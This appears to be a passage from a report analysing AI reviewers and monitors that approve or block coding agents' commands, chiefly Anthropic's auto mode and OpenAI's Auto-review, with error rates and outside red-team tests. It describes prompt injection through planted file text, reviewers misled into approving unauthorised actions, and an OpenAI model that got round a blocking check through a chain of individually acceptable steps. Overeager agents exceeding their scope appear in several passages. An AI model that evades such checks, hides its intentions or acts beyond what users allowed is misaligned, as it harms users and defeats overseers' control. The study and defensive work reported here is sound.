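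Bengio and colleagues don't require developers to define harm. The checker would treat the meaning of an instruction as another uncertainty, so its estimate would account for cautious interpretations as well as convenient ones. It would still need data about which outcomes are harmful, and they leave how to produce that data to future work.

A checker trained on records of harm could learn a theory that predicts when harm happens or one that predicts when somebody records it. The two theories give the same answers whenever the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can separate them. A checker that learned the second theory would rate as harmless an action that caused damage and hid it. The proposed solution is for the checker to keep both theories and count tampering with the records as harm, so that it would block the first attempt to tamper.

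### Small risks that add up

Like the standard probabilistic shields, Bengio's rule limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over many actions. In the slot-machine game, 25 turns at a 10% risk each would give a 93% chance of an explosion, so at that threshold even a checker that knew the true theory often failed to prevent one. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 commands, the operator would have to set the threshold at about 0.001%. Under the cautious rule, a single surviving theory with an estimate slightly above that threshold would then block a command.

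Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of this problem by writing a specification that covers a whole period. The hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to 12 hours of treatment, however often the pump changes its rate. They would approve a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but society still has to decide how much total risk to accept across all the periods.

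### Whether the checker must match the system it checks

A checker may have to understand the world about as well as the AGI it checks. If the AGI finds a new way to cause damage, a weaker checker might not foresee it, but a checker strong enough to foresee it could be dangerous too.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof that took an enormous search to find, so people can let a powerful AI system do the search without having to trust the system. They add that a world model may be simpler than the agent acting in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

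This argument is convincing for the proof but less so for the world model. The rules of chess are enough to tell whether a move is legal, but judging whether it will lose the game takes skill, or a proof that covers every reply. In the open world, people also have to specify the rules correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. Their model would instead allow for a range of things people might do, and an action would have to be safe in every case. That could work for a self-driving car, because a pedestrian can cross a road in only a limited number of ways. But people could react to an email in so many ways that the checker might have to block nearly every email an agent tries to send.

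Bengio would allow the checker to be very capable but give it no goals. LawZero has adopted the design principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. If that is true, a checker could know as much as an AGI without posing the same dangers, though someone would still have to build it by the time the AGI arrived.

Even then, the checker would have to be right about every command, while a hostile agent would need to find only one that the checker misjudges. Bengio and colleagues list this among their unsolved problems, since an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that more research is needed to establish whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. It suggests that stronger guarantees would require limits on how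 developers build the agent itself, perhaps by making it out of a Scientist AI.

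## AI reviewers that approve or block commands

Coding agents already work under a less ambitious checker, an AI reviewer, which is an ordinary language model. It doesn't prove that commands are safe or put a limit on the total risk, but it can interpret requests as people write them and doesn't need a mathematical model of the environment.

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its own coding agent, Codex, about a month later. Both replace the prompt that asks a person to approve a command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of those prompts.

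### A command's path through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a login page and then clean up old branches. In the launch version that Anthropic describes, the agent's commands would take different routes:

1. The agent searches the project for the login code. Tools that only search or read files are on a fixed allowlist, so they run without review. Narrow allow-rules that the user has written, such as one for a code formatter, also apply at this point.
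2. The agent edits the login page. Edits inside the project folder skip review too, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. The agent writes a shell command to delete the remote branches. This goes to the reviewer, as do web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A fast filter answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
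4. The filter flags the deletion, so the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It blocks the command and the agent receives the reason.

Letting the agent edit project files freely could have left a large gap, because it can write a program into a file and then run it. The reviewer is therefore instructed to judge a command by what it will do. If the agent runs a script it has just written, the reviewer evaluates the script's contents. The reviewer also treats several commands joined together as one action.

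Anthropic split the review into two stages because reasoning about every command is slow and expensive, while a quick check wrongly blocks too many commands. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the slower check can reuse most of the computation from the first, which reduces its cost.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the reviewer to approve a bad command. For example, the agent might claim that the branches it wants to delete are its own, or that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier.

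The software also removes whatever the agent's tools returned, including the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker would plant instructions. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a website "for validation". If the agent tries to do this, the reviewer can block the command without having read the file, because nothing the user said calls for sending the passwords.

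The agent reads those files, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if any text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and produce a command that the reviewer, which never saw the planted text, judges to be both safe and wanted.

Withholding tool outputs also deprives the reviewer of useful facts. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback after testing the alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Showing the reviewer only the commands produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things the user had plainly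 requested.

This arrangement complements monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The reviewer can block a command that breaks a rule even if the model's reasoning conceals its bad intentions. If the command looks harmless and only the reasoning reveals the problem, the reviewer will miss it and the reasoning monitor has to catch it.

### How the reviewer judges consent

The reviewer compares a command with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. At launch, more than 20 block rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and bypassing the checks on shared systems. A company can edit the rules and list the services it trusts. By default, the reviewer trusted only the repository the agent was working in.

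Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The reviewer should block that, because the job may belong to somebody else. It should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to act.

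Anthropic says that under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough to allow a force push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server, because the user has not said which branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user says, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

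Users can also add restrictions during a conversation. If someone says "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that the rules would otherwise allow, until the user lifts the restriction. However, the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, and the message containing it may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. This is most likely in long runs when nobody is there to repeat the restriction. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

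### Checking delegated work

Claude Code can split a job among subagents, each of which handles one part. This creates a problem for a reviewer that relies on the user's messages, because a subagent gets its instructions from the main agent. If the main agent tells a subagent to delete every merged branch on the server, that instruction looks like a clear order from a user in the subagent's record.

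Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with the real user's request. Each of the subagent's commands then goes through the usual steps. At the end, the reviewer examines everything the subagent did, in case the subagent read planted instructions. If something looks wrong, the main agent still gets the results, but with a warning. This last check can only limit what happens next, because the subagent's commands have already run. Anthropic says auto mode now also reviews messages between agents.

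### The launch tests

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of commands and reported the error rate after the fast filter alone and after both stages.

| Test set | Size | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real commands from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

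The slower check receives only commands that the filter has flagged, so it can release those commands but can't flag others. It released about 95% of the harmless commands it received and about 11% of the real overeager actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far.

The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It represents about nine of the 52 actions, and with such a small sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the fast filter, so the filter's 6.6% may look better than it would on new cases.

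In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent tried a force push. The reviewer identified the force push but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

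Better wording may not solve the whole problem, because users often leave their limits unstated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions they recorded broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs.

### What the error rates mean in use

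The value of the slower check depends on how many commands are dangerous. Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. At the launch error rates for overeager actions and ordinary traffic, the expected results would be roughly these:

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Dangerous commands that run | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9 | 1 | 849 |
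| Both stages | 8 | 2 | 40 |

The slower check prevents about 800 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous command. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the extra command deletes something like a scratch file or a customer database. Without any reviewer, all 10 dangerous commands would run. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

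The full system blocks 48 commands, of which 40 are harmless, and this share would rise if the agent improved. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, about 49 of every 50 blocks would be false alarms. A growing share of false alarms may therefore mean that the agent is behaving better, but users would still see that the reviewer is wrong nearly every time it blocks a command.

### After repeated blocks

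False blocks are tolerable because they rarely end the job. The agent gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the decision. It can usually continue after one retry.

After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the launch version stopped the agent and asked a person what to do. If the agent was running unattended, the software ended the process instead. This limited how many chances an overeager or compromised agent got. But at a 17% miss rate, an agent that issued just three dangerous commands would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer, if the misses were independent.

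False blocks also count towards the limits. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless reviewed commands, so it could hit the limit during a very long job without doing anything wrong.

Anthropic says it has since changed unattended runs so that the agent keeps working after it reaches the limit, though the blocked command still does not run. This keeps accumulated false alarms from ending overnight jobs, but it also removes the automatic stop for an agent that keeps proposing dangerous commands. If a user is present, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the command.

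### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

Auto-review runs less often because Codex starts in a sandbox that restricts most of what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default and, on a user's own computer, can typically change files only in the current workspace. Commands that stay within those limits run without review.

An agent sometimes needs permission to act outside its sandbox, for example to download a software package or edit a file in another folder. Ordinarily the request waits for a person, but with Auto-review a second Codex agent decides. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

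Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions. The main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which can lead it to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely consequences. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

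Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. OpenAI says the usual reduction is about 200-fold, though the figure depends on the work and on how a company sets up its sandbox.

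The snapshot is good evidence of convenience but provides little evidence about safety, because it does not show how many of the seven denied actions were dangerous or whether any of the 713 approved ones were. In a separate test on a sample from March, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. If the users were always right, the false-block rate was 0.9%, but some of them may have approved actions they should have refused.

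When the reviewer denies a request, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer method or ask the user, much as Claude Code does. Codex interrupts the work after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews since the user's latest instruction. Denials from before those 50 reviews no longer count toward the limit of 10, so scattered false blocks are unlikely to stop a long job. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer takes that approval into account when it checks the action again, but may still refuse if the policy does not let users override the denial.

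### How much Auto-review catches

OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches, so the miss rate is whatever remains.

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections in three attack categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The prompt-injection result covers running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included all their attack categories, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed some of the added attacks mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with it. That explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how much a miss rate depends on what the testers count as dangerous.

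The MonitoringBench score is more lenient than a catch rate for individual actions, because it counts a task as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in it. In a task with 20 actions, the reviewer has 20 chances to object, and an objection to the last one may come too late.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but this doesn't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones, which may be harder to recognise. OpenAI also gives no sample sizes for these tests, so it is hard to tell how precise its percentages are.

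Testers found they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not authorised. OpenAI is working on those cases, but Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this type of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to contain a model that strategically hides its intentions, which might make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where there is no review.

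### How the two designs differ

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Most commands other than reads, edits inside the project and anything the user's rules settle | A request to go beyond the sandbox or to use a tool that needs approval |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and tool outputs |
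| Whether it can investigate | No, although software supplies some facts | Yes, with read-only checks, which it rarely uses |
| Model at launch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning |

The difference in what triggers a review matters most for damage inside the project. Suppose an agent tries to run a shell command that deletes a folder of experimental results with no backup. Auto mode would normally send the command to its reviewer, while Codex would normally run it without review because the agent is allowed to change files in the workspace.

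The sandbox gives Codex an advantage when a command tries to reach something outside the project. If the agent does not ask for permission, the operating system stops the command without relying on a language model to recognise the danger. Auto mode does not require a sandbox, so a single dangerous command that the reviewer misses may affect anything the user's account can reach. Claude Code users can add a sandbox, which brings auto mode fairly close to OpenAI's arrangement. The agent then lists the websites that a command needs, the reviewer judges the list together with the command, and an approval opens those sites for that command only.

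The companies also give their reviewers different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer can look up who owns job abc123, but it may also read text that an attacker wrote. Neither reviewer receives the agent's hidden reasoning, but OpenAI's sees the updates that the agent writes for the user, which could contain the kind of self-justification that Anthropic removes.

Anthropic has since partly worked around the problem by having its own software check facts, such as whether a repository is public, and pass the answer to the reviewer without any text from strangers. But when Yang and colleagues gave a range of models the tool outputs and details such as each item's owner, the overall miss rate fell only when the user's request also stated the limits. Knowing that a colleague owns a file doesn't help much if the user never said whether colleagues' files were included.

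### The cost in time and computing

A review delays a command, because the command can't run until the reviewer answers. Auto mode keeps the delay down by using the fast filter for most reviews. In the example of 10,000 reviewed commands, only about 860 would need the slower check. Reads and project edits add no delay. At launch, Anthropic said auto mode might have a small effect on cost, speed and token use, but it gave no figures.

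OpenAI's reviewer reasons about every request it receives, which takes more computing per review, but it received only 7.2% of actions in the snapshot. A badly chosen sandbox would raise that share. If a company's routine work keeps triggering reviews, OpenAI advises making narrow changes to the sandbox's boundary, such as adding one folder that the agent may write to. OpenAI says it monitors the added delay, but it has not given a figure in seconds either, so it is not clear which system is faster.

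Charging users for the reviewer would give them another reason to switch it off. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code customers on its individual and Team plans for the extra tokens the reviewer uses. It has also moved much of the reviewing to its own servers, where the check is part of the agent's normal requests instead of a separate call. The online guide *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates the change to server-side review by default to 19 September. If the server fails to return a decision on a command, Claude Code blocks the command, so the failure delays work but does not let commands run unchecked.

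### Changes since launch

Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers. Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July and began making it the default on 14 August, starting with individual and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Many people now rely on the reviewer without having chosen it, and some may not know enough about programming to recognise a bad decision.

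The default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the list of blocked actions is much longer, with additions such as disabling a security test and deleting files whose names match a pattern from a shared temporary folder. Anthropic has loosened other rules. At launch, the reviewer blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. It now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working, though it still checks what the push contains, and the server can impose its own restrictions.

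OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July, and the version that Yang and colleagues tested used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. In November, OpenAI's engineers were still changing how the reviewer handles its history, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted, which suggests that the newer reviewers should do better. But the error rates from launch are for models that neither product now uses by default, and even a better model won't have the limits that a user forgot to state.

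## What reviewers catch and miss

How good an AI reviewer needs to be depends partly on how well people were checking commands before it replaced them.

### How well people check commands

Anthropic measured this before making auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it.

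The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval rates in real use are consistent with this, but they are much weaker evidence than the planted command, for which the right answer is known. Anthropic reported that users accepted 97% of prompts in August, up from 93% at launch. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything, because nearly all commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely, but people can also reject a safe plan because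 they want the work done differently.

The study has its own limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no customer database to lose and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in the study could do damage. Those who saw 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. But even if developers at work caught three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half of what auto mode caught.

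I would expect people to do better where the danger depends on what the user wants, and the study didn't test that.

Unlike the developer, a reviewer can only infer whether an old branch is still needed. The study also gives no false-block rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at that level or above appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

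These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm happens in ordinary use. The comparison supports the experiment but couldn't replace it, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The auto-mode percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more auto-mode sessions for trivial reasons, even though nobody would be safer.

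### Why asking more often can make things worse

Reviewers make mistakes because of fatigue, but also because many prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let commands run without asking in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. For example, a prompt may show only an instruction to run a setup script, so the user approves the script without seeing what it contains.

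*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It argues that a guard that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, even though it nominally provides more oversight.

Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. If a person has to approve all 1,000 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, they catch 0.5 on average. If software refers only 20 commands, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 17% of those 8, they catch about 1.4 on average. The second arrangement catches more even though two dangerous commands never reach the person. It would probably do even better in practice, because someone who finds that many of the referred commands are dangerous has a reason to keep reading.

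A command that reviewers miss may also go unnoticed afterwards. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Tests by outside groups

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

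The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to them. But the 7% miss rate also covers the attacks Apollo had shared, so the rate for new ones may be higher. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses problems in everyday use. Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the hardened version, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from blocking more overall.

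One design question from the pilot in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) is when such a reviewer should step in. A reviewer that objects as soon as an agent writes a risky change will stop a lot of work that would never have done harm, while one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to catch it.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each on every model. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

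| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (average) | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode's zero is weak evidence that its reviewer works, because the column beside it shows that the Claude models resisted almost every attack unaided. Without the reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so it had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's arrangement let more attacks through but cut the number of successes by about 70%, which is better evidence that an added safeguard has an effect. Some of that reduction may have come from the sandbox, because the mode without the reviewer also lacked a sandbox.

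The number of attempts also overstates how much the test covered. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure would put each Claude model's failure rate below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the number of independent attempts is closer to 72, and the bound rises to about 4%. The comparison between companies is limited too, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

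Later that month, Willison (2026) described an outside researcher's demonstration in which auto mode let harmful code run and, in a few runs, blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. A false block can therefore cause damage as well as delay. A low miss rate on one set of attacks also does not guarantee a low rate on another. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that a monitor the UK's AI Security Institute examined missed under 1% of standard attacks but up to 23% of better-prepared ones.

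### When the user leaves the limits unstated

Most of these tests used commands that would be dangerous no matter who asked for them. Yang and colleagues studied the harder case, in which a command is wrong only because it goes beyond what the user meant. They gave 128 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent with a similar reviewer. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files or branches. An answer key defined what the agent could change, but the requests often left part of this out. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files.

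The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked many authorised ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could tell the two apart. They then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
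|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Making a reviewer stricter normally reduces misses but increases false blocks, whereas stating the limits reduced both. Switching to a stronger model was much less effective. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 of 24 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the slower stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

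The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so readers shouldn't expect a miss rate of 54% to 93% in ordinary work. The sentences added to the instructions came from the answer key, whereas a real user would forget some details. Some errors remained even with complete instructions. In one run, Codex's reviewer recognised that 30 medium-risk actions had little authorisation but still approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

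Clear limits helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

A series of commands can do harm even if a reviewer would be right to allow each one on its own. OpenAI found this with the long-running model whose internal use it paused in 2026. In one case, after a check blocked it, the model took steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard must assess whether an action is allowed and also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

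This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade anyone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

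They tested whether better prompts help people notice. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and two-thirds of the unsafe ones were harmful only in light of earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
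| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even the short description did much better than the prompts in Anthropic's study, probably because people pay attention when half the requests are bad. Fifty careful decisions at 33 seconds each would take almost half an hour, so a prompt like this suits a few consequential commands a day.

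Software can do the same tracing. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent did and assumes every new file contains the data used to create it, much as CaMeL's labels follow data. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports the result as unknown, and the strict version blocks the command. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, it cut the share of harmful effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%.

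The whole-session monitor that OpenAI added in response is more general, because it looks for any sign that the model is getting round a user's restriction or a safety boundary. Nobody has to define the forbidden data flow in advance, but like the command reviewers, the monitor depends on a model's judgement. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since been reducing needless interruptions.

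Whole-session review also has to run at suitable intervals. If a monitor reread everything after each of 1,000 commands, it would read about 500,000 commands in total. Reviewing after every 50 commands would cut that to 10,500, but up to 49 commands could run before the next review. Storing earlier computation reduces the work of rereading, though a monitor can still miss the few lines that matter in a very long record. A practical system would probably keep the command reviewer for steps nobody can undo and use the slower review to find patterns that build up over many commands.

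Neither check reliably catches a model that hides its intentions well, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge about Auto-review. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in December that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### How much a second check adds

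Since every check misses something, developers combine them, and a command runs only if all of them allow it. The chance that a dangerous command gets past two checks is

(chance that the first misses it) × (chance that the second misses it, given that the first did).

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous commands. Of 1,000 such commands, the first lets through 100. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second lets through 10 of those, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 50 commands run, and the combined rate is 5%. Each reviewer's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so a developer has to test both reviewers on the same commands to find the combined rate.

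Anthropic's study tested whether a person would catch the commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a person's review to auto mode would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, and the person would have had to answer a prompt for every command.

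AI reviewers may share even more errors with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

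A second reviewer bought from another company may still make many of the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar agreement in forecasting and suggests that this is because the models learn from much of the same public text, go through similar training on human feedback and have similar architectures. None of these tests involved approving commands, so the correlation between two command reviewers' errors could be higher or lower.

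The agent and its reviewer can also make the same mistakes. If both learned from similar text that "clean up old branches" usually means deleting remote ones, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistaken command to delete them.

Reviewers can share errors even if they were trained differently. If a user never says that colleagues' files are off limits, two reviewers that read the same request will both lack that fact. Layers are therefore likely to be more independent if they see different evidence. For example, a command reviewer, a monitor of the model's reasoning, and a program that traces where a file's contents came from can fail for different reasons. Using different methods also helps. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a combination of varied monitors missed 6% of attacks, while the best single monitor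 missed 33%.

Extra reviewers also block more harmless commands. If two reviewers each wrongly blocked 5% of harmless commands and their errors were independent, together they would block almost 10%. Requiring both to object would avoid this, but then a dangerous command would run whenever either reviewer missed it.

Layers that don't interpret language avoid many of these shared errors. Willison agrees with the researcher behind the August demonstration that anyone who might attract an attacker should run unattended agents in a sandbox. Sandboxes also fail, as OpenAI's did in July, but not because a request was vague. A server that keeps deleted branches for 30 days can restore a colleague's work even if the user, the agent and the reviewer all misunderstood one another.
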